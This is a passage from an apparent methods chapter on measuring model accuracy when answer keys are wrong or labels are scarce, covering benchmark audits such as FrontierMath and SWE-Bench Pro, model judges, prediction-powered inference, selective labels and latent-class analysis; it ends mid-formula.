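If 10% of labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82%. The gap shrinks from five percentage points to four, a factor of 1 − 2e, where e is the share of wrong labels. If both models answer the same cases, an evaluator needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)², or 1.6, times as many cases to detect the smaller gap. When half the labels are wrong, they carry no information and every model scores 50%.

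An evaluator who has audited the labels can reverse the calculation:

a = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e).

An observed accuracy of 86% with a label error rate e of 10% gives a corrected accuracy of 95%. The correction is sensitive to e. If the audit shows only that e is between 8% and 12%, the true accuracy could be between 93% and 97%, before counting the sampling error in the score. A result well above 100% means the estimate of e is too high or the errors are not random.

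Label errors can distort other metrics far more than accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis and 10% of the chart labels are wrong at random. The charts correctly list 90 of the septic patients, but they also list 90 of the 900 other patients as septic. A perfect model would flag only the 100 patients who have sepsis. Its observed accuracy would be 90%, but its observed true positive rate would be only 50% (90 of 180), because half of the patients labelled septic are not.

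On a test with free answers, such as a mathematics problem whose answer is a large number, a model that makes a mistake is very unlikely to hit on the same wrong number as the key. The second term of the formula almost disappears, leaving

observed accuracy ≈ a(1 − e).

A perfect model therefore scores about 1 − e, and no model should score much higher. Multiple-choice tests fall in between. If each question has k options and mistakes are random, a wrong answer matches a wrong key one time in k − 1, so the second term becomes (1 − a)e / (k − 1).

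### Errors that a model shares with the labels

These formulas fail if a model tends to be wrong on the same cases as the labels. Let *s* be the share of all cases on which both are wrong. On a yes/no task, the model disagrees with the label only when exactly one of them is wrong, which gives

observed accuracy = a − e + 2s.

If the errors are random, s is (1 − a)e and this reduces to the earlier formula. But s can be much larger. Suppose that 100 labels in a set of 1,000 are wrong. Model A makes 50 mistakes, 5 of them on mislabelled cases, as expected by chance. Model B learned from records with the same faults as the labels, and 80 of its 100 mistakes are on mislabelled cases. Model A scores 0.95 − 0.10 + 0.01 = 86%, and model B scores 0.90 − 0.10 + 0.16 = 96%, ten points higher even though it is less accurate.

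A model and an answer key can share errors even if nobody trained the model on the test, because both may draw on the same faulty source. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 questions to which a published text, such as an EU regulation, and its later official correction give different answers. Of the 295 responses, 127 gave one of the two versions, and 57 of those (45%) gave the erroneous one. For example, all five models said that a certain test of food packaging was optional, although the corrected regulation makes it mandatory. With an answer key based on the uncorrected text, all five would have received a point.

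In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten well-known test sets and paid people to check them. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in each set were wrong, and at least 6% in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Larger models sometimes reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones did, so correcting the labels could move a smaller model ahead of a larger one.

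### Rechecking only the failures

If an evaluator checks the answer key only where a model's answer differs from it, the score can rise but not fall, because the check corrects errors in the key that lowered the score and misses those that raised it. The two models in the previous example show how misleading this can be.

| | True accuracy | Score on original labels | Score after rechecking only the cases marked wrong |
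|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 86% | 95.5% |
| Model B | 90% | 96% | 98% |

The partial recheck nearly recovers the true accuracy of model A, which shares few errors with the labels. It makes an already bad estimate for model B worse, because 80 of that model's 100 mistakes are among the answers that nobody rechecks.

Checks for wrong labels are often partial. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, rechecked the exam questions that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong keys. This procedure could not find a wrong key that several models had matched. *The Shared Word* (2026), which tested models on Dutch word puzzles, first reviewed the answers marked wrong for only some models. Because this was unfair to the other models, it also checked every unreviewed answer that occurred at least six times across its experiments. Only three of these 532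 answers deserved credit, and every model was rescored with the expanded key. This made the comparison fairer but could not remove points that a model had received by mistake.

Answers marked wrong are a good place to look for wrong labels. An evaluator can check a larger share of them without biasing the corrected score, provided the evaluator also samples the answers marked right and weights each group by its size. Suppose 140 of model A's 1,000 answers are marked wrong and 860 are marked right. The evaluator checks 100 from the first group and finds that 68 were actually correct, then checks 200 from the second and finds that 199 were correct. The estimated number of correct answers is 0.68 × 140 + 0.995 × 860 ≈ 951, or 95.1%, close to the true 95%.

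Estimating how many items in a benchmark are faulty requires the same weighting. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop using a popular set of 500 programming tasks. According to Useful Machines, a technology site, OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve and found material faults in 59.4% of them. That rate applies only to the tasks o3 struggled with. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark, and the total could be higher if some of the other 362 tasks are also faulty.

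### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. More than 60 mathematicians helped create it, and other experts reviewed each problem. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that a second review of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a second version in June, after people had reviewed the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the final counts.

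| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in v1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |
| Problems in v2 | 295 | 43 |

Together these 147 problems are 42% of the original 350. Bad luck in sampling is unlikely to explain the earlier figure of 5%. Even with a subsample of only 20 problems, one error would give a 95% confidence interval with an upper limit of 24%. The benchmark grew after 2024, so the later problems may have been worse, and the two reviews may have counted different things as errors. But the first reviewers probably also missed many errors. Solving one of these problems can take a specialist days, and a reviewer who doesn't solve it from scratch can easily overlook a missing assumption.

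Scores rose sharply on FrontierMath v2, the corrected version. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives GPT-5.5's v1 scores as 51.7% on Tiers 1–3 and 35.4% on Tier 4. The consultancy Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) lists its v2 score on Tier 4 as 72.5%, and shows Google's AI co-mathematician rising from 48% to about 76%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led on v2 with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch said that all scores were higher but rankings were similar.

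The free-answer formula accounts for much of this. With errors in 38% of Tier 4 problems, a model whose true accuracy is 72.5% should score about 0.725 × 0.62 = 45% on v1. GPT-5.5 scored lower, but the margin of error on some 50 problems is about 13 percentage points, and the two runs may have used different settings. The formula also explains the stable rankings, because it multiplies every model's score by the same factor. FrontierMath answers are nearly impossible to guess, so a weak model has little chance of gaining points by matching a wrong key.

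The errors affected what people concluded about the limits of AI. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, an analysis of the benchmark's first version, Epoch AI counted a problem as solved if any of a system's attempts succeeded. The best system reached 49% in 16 attempts. Epoch presented the plateau as a limit on the models, but with errors in 43% of Tiers 1–3, even a perfect mathematician might have scored only about 57%. The highest possible score was probably somewhat higher, since a model can sometimes work out what the writer of a faulty question intended.

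### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose public part has 731 programming tasks from the history of real software projects. A model must write code that passes hidden tests, which serve as the answer key. Within eight months, the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation in July.

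OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of tasks flagged by an automated filter. The filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the project's files, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before using the filter's analysis. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

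Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit may have missed broken tasks among them. The engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task was never "not broken", but without unflagged tasks for comparison, we can't tell how often they would have found fault with an ordinary one. The post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. That figure is lower partly because it covers only tasks that reject good solutions.

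OpenAI's 30% also includes tasks with weak tests, which accept incomplete solutions. This was the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agents. If all the broken tasks rejected correct code, no model should have scored much above 70%, yet the best pass rate was 80.3%. Weak tests can explain part of the excess. Models may also have guessed, or remembered from training, details that the tests require but the instructions omit, such as the exact name of a class. The corrected score could therefore be higher or lower than the published one, and an evaluator can't calculate it from the error rate alone.

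### Unanimous disagreement on MMLU

If many models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, the key may well be wrong. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this idea on MMLU, the benchmark of academic questions. They ran 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 questions, as reported in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key.

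The key was wrong in 63 of these cases, and the other six remained unresolved. The expert review MMLU-Redux, introduced in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had already dealt with 34 of the 63, and Yue and Vance found the other 29. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a different option for the second. One of the 63 questions asked what happens to American net exports and GDP when someone in the United States buys a Chinese-made entertainment system. The key's answer was that both fall, but the models all answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models were right because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it takes from net exports.

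So a unanimous objection to an MMLU key was nearly always justified, but the method missed most of the known errors. MMLU-Redux had already corrected the keys of 85 of the 5,406 questions, and the 12 models unanimously rejected only 34 of the original keys, missing the other 51 (60%). An evaluator who corrected only the 63 keys would leave in place every wrong key that at least one model agreed with, and these errors are the most likely to distort a comparison between models.

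The known errors also allow a rough estimate of the total. If the method catches 40% of errors in general and it found 63, there are about 158 wrong keys, or 2.9% of the questions. This assumes that the 85 known errors are typical. If they are easier to spot than the rest, the total is higher.

### Models as auditors

The FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro audits both used AI to find suspicious items and people to make or check the final decisions. They did so because few people can check a research-level mathematics problem and their time is expensive. But an AI auditor that resembles the models under test may make the same mistakes. It could then replace a correct label with the models' wrong answer, which would raise their scores.

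Agreement among several models is only limited evidence that a label is wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examines three models on MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), the researchers collected eight candidate answers to each question on several medical tests. On three of the tests, 13% to 22% of unanimous answers differed from the answer key, and on a harder one, 79% did. The key is probably wrong in some of these cases too, but the vote alone is not enough to identify them.

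Less demanding voting rules find more wrong labels but also raise more false alarms. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) used a committee of three AI judges that saw an image and a yes/no question but no stored label or model answer. A majority was enough to dispute a label. In a sample of 100 apparent model failures, people had found 37 wrong labels, and the committee disputed 35 of them. It also disputed 12 labels that were right, in cases where the model was at fault. If an evaluator had let the committee change the labels, at least a quarter of its changes would have been mistakes.

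Some programs estimate the number of wrong labels from the patterns a trained model has learned, without any new labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) gives results for one such method on several datasets. When researchers inserted random errors into 20.3% of the labels in a set of small photographs, the method estimated about 19.4%. When the errors came from human annotators, it estimated 4.3% to 4.7% with the same kind of model, against a true rate of 8.3%. On a harder set with human errors, it estimated about 19% against a true rate of 41.3%. People confuse images that look alike, and a model that learns the same confusion will tend not to flag the wrong labels. An automatic count is therefore a poor substitute for a random sample checked by people.

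A model can still be a useful auditor if the evaluator designs the audit to account for these weaknesses. *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to check the answer keys of 612 medical questions. Most were questions that all 12 tested models had missed or on which the four best models disagreed, but 60 were chosen at random from those that every model had answered correctly. The researchers did not tell the auditor which group a question came from or what any model had answered, and it chose its own answer before rating the key. They then instructed a second AI reviewer to defend the published key, and a flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

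The review upheld 125 of the 136 flags. Dropping those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged, except that two models tied at 86.83% now scored 89.87% and 89.56%. Part of the rise comes from how questions were chosen for the audit, which covered every question that all the models had missed but only a sample of those they had all got right. Both the audit and the review relied on AI, so they would have missed any mistake shared by the auditor, the reviewer and the tested models.

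The best protection is evidence from outside the models, such as a textbook, the corrected text of a law or a proof. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) checked 27 disputed questions, some of them about contracts, against their source documents. The source supported the key in 10 cases. In 14 the question was invalid or the source did not settle it, and three were borderline. According to one key, a contract granted no rights to user guides and manuals, although the contract explicitly granted rights to documentation. Siding with the models every time would have replaced ten correct keys. An evaluator can also measure an AI auditor directly by planting known errors among the items and counting how many it finds.

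Some doubtful labels usually remain after an audit, and the evaluator can account for that uncertainty in the result. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* used the relabelled cases to estimate how often each original label should have been a different one. It then redrew every label at random according to those rates and recalculated the findings, 2,000 times. If a difference between two models keeps the same sign in nearly all runs, label errors of the kind the audit found are unlikely to have caused it.

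## Evaluating when trusted labels are few, late or missing

An audit works only if somebody can find the right answer for any case in the sample, which is often impossible. An expert may have time to grade only 200 answers out of 10,000. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. Once a hospital has treated a patient because of an alert, it can't see what would have happened without the treatment. Each situation needs its own evaluation method. Here, a trusted label is one from a method reliable enough to stand for the target, such as a biopsy or a careful expert's grade.

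### Correcting a model judge with a few trusted labels

No program can look up the right summary of a report, and experts' time is expensive, so evaluators often use a model judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of the practice, describes judges that choose the better of two answers and judges that score one answer at a time. A model judge can grade 10,000 answers cheaply, but its mistakes directly affect the score.

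Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to correct for those mistakes with a small random sample of trusted labels. The evaluator takes the judge's average grade on all items and subtracts the average amount by which the judge was too generous on the trusted ones:

estimate = average grade on all items − average of (grade − trusted label) on the trusted items.

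Suppose a judge passes 82% of 10,000 answers. An expert grades a random 200 of them and finds that 76% are correct, but the judge passed 84% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate on the sample was eight percentage points too high, so the estimated share of correct answers among all 10,000 is 82% − 8% = 74%. Survey statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call the "difference estimator".

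The standard error depends mainly on how often the judge and the expert differ. With n trusted labels and N judged items,

standard error = √(variance of (grade − label) / n + variance of grades / N).

If the judge and the trusted labels differ on 12% of items, the first variance is 0.12 − 0.08² ≈ 0.114 and the standard error is about 2.4 points. The 200 trusted labels alone would give 76% with a standard error of 3.0 points. Almost all of the remaining error comes from the 200 trusted labels, so grading another 10,000 answers with the judge would barely reduce it.

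A later version of the method weights the judge's contribution:

estimate = trusted average + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the trusted items).

Setting λ to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best λ depends on how closely grades and labels correlate. In this example it is about 0.74, which gives an estimate of 74.5% with a standard error of 2.3 points. If the grades don't correlate with the labels, the best λ is zero, so the judge doesn't make the estimate worse. In practice, though, the evaluator has to estimate λ from the trusted labels.

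Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on translations that people had already scored. They repeatedly hid most of the human scores and estimated the difference in quality between two translation systems. When they used only a model judge, their 95% confidence intervals were narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. When they combined the judge with the visible human scores, the intervals contained it close to the intended 95% of the time and were narrower than those from the visible human scores alone. With few trusted labels, the usual significance test could report false differences too often, so they recommend a permutation test instead.

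The trusted items must be a random sample of the items being scored. The judge must also be independent of those trusted items, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out. An evaluator who rewrites the judge's instructions until the judge agrees with the 200 expert grades therefore needs new expert grades for the correction.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that allows a non-random trusted sample. It uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of right answers it passes) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it fails):

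accuracy = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the judge passed 148 of the 152 right answers and failed 28 of the 48 wrong ones, so its sensitivity is 97% and its specificity 58%. The formula gives 72%, with a standard error of about 4.0 points. That error is larger than it would be using the human labels alone, because the formula ignores the share of right answers in the random sample, which is a direct estimate of the model's accuracy. The formula becomes useful when that share doesn't reflect the model's accuracy, for example because someone deliberately collected equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None would have given a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an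 easier benchmark.

A judge's sensitivity and specificity can differ between models, so reusing rates measured on one model's answers to correct another's score can increase the error. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) gives an example from a set of biology questions, on which Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The raw grades of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with shared rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at recognising Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's, and the correction magnified the mismatch. Prediction-powered inference with separate trusted labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model,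 with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when these rates are low or differ between models.

### How many trusted labels a judge can save

If judge grades are plentiful, they reduce the number of trusted labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between grades and labels. In the example the squared correlation is 0.42, so estimating accuracy to within three percentage points would take about 450 trusted labels with the judge, compared with about 780 without it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating the required sample size, and warns that treating the judge's grades as trusted labels underestimates it.

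Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model is right, the squared correlation cannot exceed 0.5. The judge can then save at most half of the trusted labels, however many items it grades. This limit holds for every unbiased way of combining yes/no grades with a random sample of trusted labels.

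A strong model makes few mistakes, and a judge has to find those few to be informative. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge wrongly fails seven of the 90 and wrongly passes five of the ten mistakes. The judge agrees with the truth on 88% of answers, while one that passed everything would agree on 90% and provide no information about which answers were right. The squared correlation between this judge's verdicts and the truth is only 0.15, so 200 trusted labels with the judge are about as informative as 235 without it.

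High agreement does not guarantee a correct ranking either. A judge that is right 85% of the time could be 15 points too generous to one model and 15 points too harsh to another, so without a correction the evaluator can be sure of the order only if their scores differ by more than 30 points. In the worst case the ranking reverses. Suppose the judge scores yes/no answers by comparing them with its own, and every model under test correctly answers all the questions that the judge does. A better model then differs from a worse one only by correctly answering more of the questions the judge gets wrong, and it loses a point for each because its answer doesn't match the judge's.

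In experiments on MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found that using a model as judge cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The reduction was somewhat larger when the judge gave a probability instead of a yes or no. The maximum reduction is also larger if judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges could reduce the labels needed by up to three quarters. Checking an answer against a detailed marking scheme may well be easier than producing the answer, but deciding which of two research ideas is better may not be easier than coming up with them.

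### Tests of model judges

Recent tests fit this pattern. In *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents investigate simulated break-ins, the judges use a detailed marking scheme, and their scores correlated at 0.96 with a security expert's. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas for qualities such as novelty and soundness. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.57 between the experts themselves. Squaring the judges' correlations with the experts, 0.96 and 0.59, gives potential savings of about 92% and 35%. These figures are probably optimistic, because both correlations pool the work of several systems and will tend to be lower within a single system's work.

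*InsightPro* justifies using the judge on the grounds that it agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other. This is a weak standard when the experts agree so little. Such comparisons can also favour the judge. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when raters disagree, comparing a judge with their pooled label often makes it appear to match or surpass people. Pooling removes some of each rater's errors, so a judge can agree with the pooled label more than two raters agree with each other, even if it is no better than either of them. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) also used pooled labels, but its evidence is much stronger because it compared its judges with each of the five experts separately as well, and found kappas from 0.66 to 0.88.

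Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where experts chose between two answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 85% of the expert choices but had a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't fully explain it, because 85% agreement on two equally common choices would give a kappa of 0.70. The 85% excludes pairs that experts called ties, while the kappa probably includes them. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the same judge had a kappa of 0.84. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, so an evaluator has to test a judge on the task at hand.

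Having a judge grade the same answers repeatedly is not enough to test it. Two of the 21 judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts every time but strongly favoured answers in one position. Evaluators can detect this bias by presenting each pair of answers in both orders. Collecting more test items doesn't remove it, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) says that more items don't reduce the error added by differences between judges either.

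Judges may also favour their own answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared four AI systems' answers to medical questions, and three of the systems were then given the same task. The judges mostly agreed with the physicians on the best system, OpenEvidence, but not on the order of the others. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers highly, while the physicians put them last. Pooling the three judges did not help, as the average rank correlation with the physicians was −0.07.

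Rank correlation is a crude measure with only four systems, and the physicians barely distinguished Claude Opus 4.8 from Gemini 3.1 Pro on accuracy. Their labels were also noisy, with kappas from 0.09 to 0.38. OpenEvidence supplied the main set of questions and sent out the survey, which is a reason to be cautious about its win, but less of a reason to doubt the judges' self-preference.

### Outcomes recorded only for some cases

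Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of trusted labels, but selective labels are not a random sample. A bank sees repayment only for loans it approved, and a hospital mostly biopsies patients whose scans look suspicious. Medical researchers use the term "verification bias" for the resulting error in a test's measured accuracy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of selective labels in fields including hiring, financial auditing and wildlife conservation.

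Suppose a model flags the scans of 100 out of 1,000 patients, and biopsies find cancer in 40 of those 100. The hospital also biopsies a random 90 of the 900 unflagged patients and finds one cancer. Each of these 90 represents ten unflagged patients, so the model probably missed about ten cancers.

| Metric | Biopsied patients only | All 1,000, after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 40 / 41 = 98% | 40 / 50 = 80% |
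| Specificity | 89 / 149 = 60% | 890 / 950 = 94% |
| Base rate | 41 / 190 = 22% | 50 / 1,000 = 5% |
| Positive predictive value | 40 / 100 = 40% | 40 / 100 = 40% |

The positive predictive value can still be calculated because it depends only on flagged scans, all of which have a biopsy. The selection rate needs no outcomes. The ratio between two models' true positive rates can also be calculated if the hospital biopsies every scan that either model flags. If one model finds 40 cancers and another finds 44, the second has a true positive rate 1.1 times as high, however many cancers both missed. The true positive rate itself, specificity and AUROC all need information about unflagged cases.

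The weighted estimate of 80% is imprecise because it is based on a single cancer. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed cancers among these 900 patients runs from 1 to about 52, so the true positive rate could be between 43% and 98%. The hospital could learn more from the same 90 biopsies by choosing more of them from scans that scored just below the threshold, where missed cancers are most likely. It would then weight each result by one over the patient's chance of selection. Biopsies of people with clean scans are hard to justify, so hospitals often follow patients for a year or more instead.

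Without any checks, the evaluator can only calculate bounds on the true positive rate. If none of the 900 unflagged patients has cancer, the rate is 100%, and if all of them do, it is 4%. Outside knowledge can narrow this range. If a cancer registry suggests that between 4.5% and 6% of such patients have cancer, there are 45 to 60 cancers in all and the model found between 67% and 89% of them.

The same reasoning applies to a bank that wants to test a new lending model on old records. Suppose the model would approve 1,000 past applicants. The bank approved 900 of them, and 45 defaulted. Nobody knows how many of the other 100 would have defaulted, so the default rate under the new model would be between 4.5% and 14.5%. The bank can replace these bounds with an estimate if it approves a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject and accepts the losses from those who default.

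Researchers often try to avoid that cost by assuming that rejected applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same recorded details. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for this to work. Among applicants with the same recorded details, approval must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of applicant must have had some chance of approval. If a loan officer turned people down because of something they said in an interview that was not recorded, the first condition fails, and the data can support only bounds rather than a single estimate.

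Recording everything the officer knew would not solve the problem by itself. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that standard corrections often fail even when the decision-makers used nothing outside the data. If officers always reject a certain kind of applicant, there are no outcomes from such applicants to reweight. De-Arteaga and her colleagues propose using the consistency of experts' decisions to fill such gaps. This is reasonable if experts are consistent because they are right, but it would also build any prejudice they share into the labels.

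### Outcomes that the model's own use changes

Even if a hospital records an outcome for every patient, it may be unable to use those outcomes to score a model that doctors act on. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. After an alert, doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment prevents the drop in blood pressure, the model appears from the records to have overestimated the risk.

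In the earlier hospital example, the model flags 170 patients, 80 of whom will become septic without treatment. We now assume that doctors see the alerts and that prompt treatment prevents sepsis in half of the 80.

| | True positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts on the alerts | 80 / 100 = 80% | 80 / 170 = 47% |
| Treatment prevents half of the flagged cases | 40 / 60 = 67% | 40 / 170 = 24% |
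| Treatment prevents all of the flagged cases | 0 / 20 = 0% | 0 / 170 = 0% |

The model scores worse the more its alerts help patients. Retraining it on these records would lead it to rate such patients as low risk and stop issuing alerts for them.

Conversely, a model can look more accurate because it causes harm. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die, and 60 of them would die even with full treatment. If doctors withhold treatment because of the prediction and 95 die, the positive predictive value rises from 60% to 95%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows when a model can harm patients in this way and still be good at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after deployment. It also shows that a decline in that ability may be a sign of benefit. Accuracy after deployment therefore doesn't reveal whether the model is helping.

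Evaluators have three main ways to deal with this.

| Method | What the evaluator does | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Runs the model on current patients but hides its output from staff | How well it predicts outcomes under existing care | Cannot show whether alerts help |
| Randomised alerts | Shows some alerts, chosen at random, and hides the rest | Accuracy without the alert, and the effect of the alert | Some patients go without a warning |
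| Causal adjustment | Uses records to estimate what would have happened without treatment | The same, without hiding any alerts | Fails if doctors acted on something the records omit |

The Mass General Brigham test of Epic's sepsis model was silent in this sense. A silent trial keeps the model from affecting outcomes, but doctors still affect them by treating the patients they are worried about. The trial has to take place before launch, so it can't detect a later decline in the model's performance.

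With randomised alerts, the hospital might show staff 85 of the 170 alerts and hide the other 85. If 40 patients in the hidden group become septic, the positive predictive value is 40 / 85 = 47%, which is the model's accuracy when nobody acts on its alerts. If only 20 patients in the shown group become septic, the alerts prevented sepsis in about 24% of that group, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 37%. Only this design measures both accuracy and benefit without assumptions about how doctors choose which patients to treat. Nurses may still learn from the visible alerts which patients to watch and change how they treat the others, so hospitals sometimes randomise whole wards instead. Hiding alerts is easiest to defend when a model is new and nobody knows whether it helps.

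Causal adjustment addresses a problem that Guerdan and colleagues describe, which is that the records show each patient's outcome under only one of the possible decisions. Suppose doctors treated 110 of the 170 flagged patients, and 12 of the 60 untreated ones became septic. The positive predictive value appears to be 20%, but doctors had treated the patients who looked worst. To adjust for this, the evaluator can compare patients with similar lactate results.

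| Flagged patients | Number | Untreated | Untreated who became septic | Expected cases if nobody were treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate | 100 | 10 | 7 (70%) | 70 |
| Normal lactate | 70 | 50 | 5 (10%) | 7 |
| Total | 170 | 60 | 12 (20%) | 77 |

The adjusted positive predictive value is 77 / 170 = 45%, close to the true 47%. But the estimate depends mostly on ten untreated patients with high lactate. If doctors left those ten untreated because they looked well in some way the doctors didn't record, the estimate is too low, and no one could detect the error from the data.

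### Several imperfect tests and no trusted labels

Sometimes no test is good enough to serve as ground truth. *Toward an operative diagnosis in sepsis* argues that this is true of sepsis and turns to latent-class analysis. A latent-class model estimates how accurate each imperfect test is from the pattern of agreement among the tests, as the Dawid–Skene method does for raters. Psychologists have long used related methods to study things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence.

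Suppose a model flags 60 patients for sepsis and a laboratory test flags 50, neither raises false alarms, and 30 patients appear on both lists. The model found 30 of the laboratory test's 50 patients, or 60%. If the two methods miss patients independently of each other, the model should also have found about 60% of all septic patients. Since it flagged 60, there must be about 100 septic patients in total.

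Real tests do raise false alarms, which adds unknowns. Two yes/no tests in one population give three independent counts, but there are five unknowns: the base rate and each test's sensitivity and specificity. Adding a third test solves the problem, with seven counts for seven unknowns. So does adding a second population instead, with six counts for six unknowns. This second approach is called the Hui–Walter method. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of sheep and goats, lists its three assumptions: each test must be equally accurate in both populations, the base rates must differ, and the tests must be conditionally independent, meaning that among patients with the same true condition, one test's errors don't help predict another's.

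Conditional independence often fails. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons: tests may measure the same substance, or all of them may miss mild cases. If the simplified example included another 50 patients whose sepsis was too mild for either test to detect, the lists would be the same. The evaluator would still calculate 100 septic patients and a sensitivity of 60%, although the true figures would be 150 and 40%.

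Analysts can add terms for the dependence, but these are further unknowns. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, note that the data may then no longer determine a unique answer. Using more tests can provide enough counts to estimate some of these extra terms. The sheep and goat study used four tests, which give 15 counts for nine basic unknowns, so it could allow for dependence between the two that measured the same biological process. It helps to decide which tests are likely to share errors, based on how they work, before looking at the results.

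For machine-learning models, there is usually good reason to expect shared errors. A sepsis model that learned from chart diagnoses, for example, is not independent of the charts. Several model judges are not independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, with the majority view of 100 people as the truth. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

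k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

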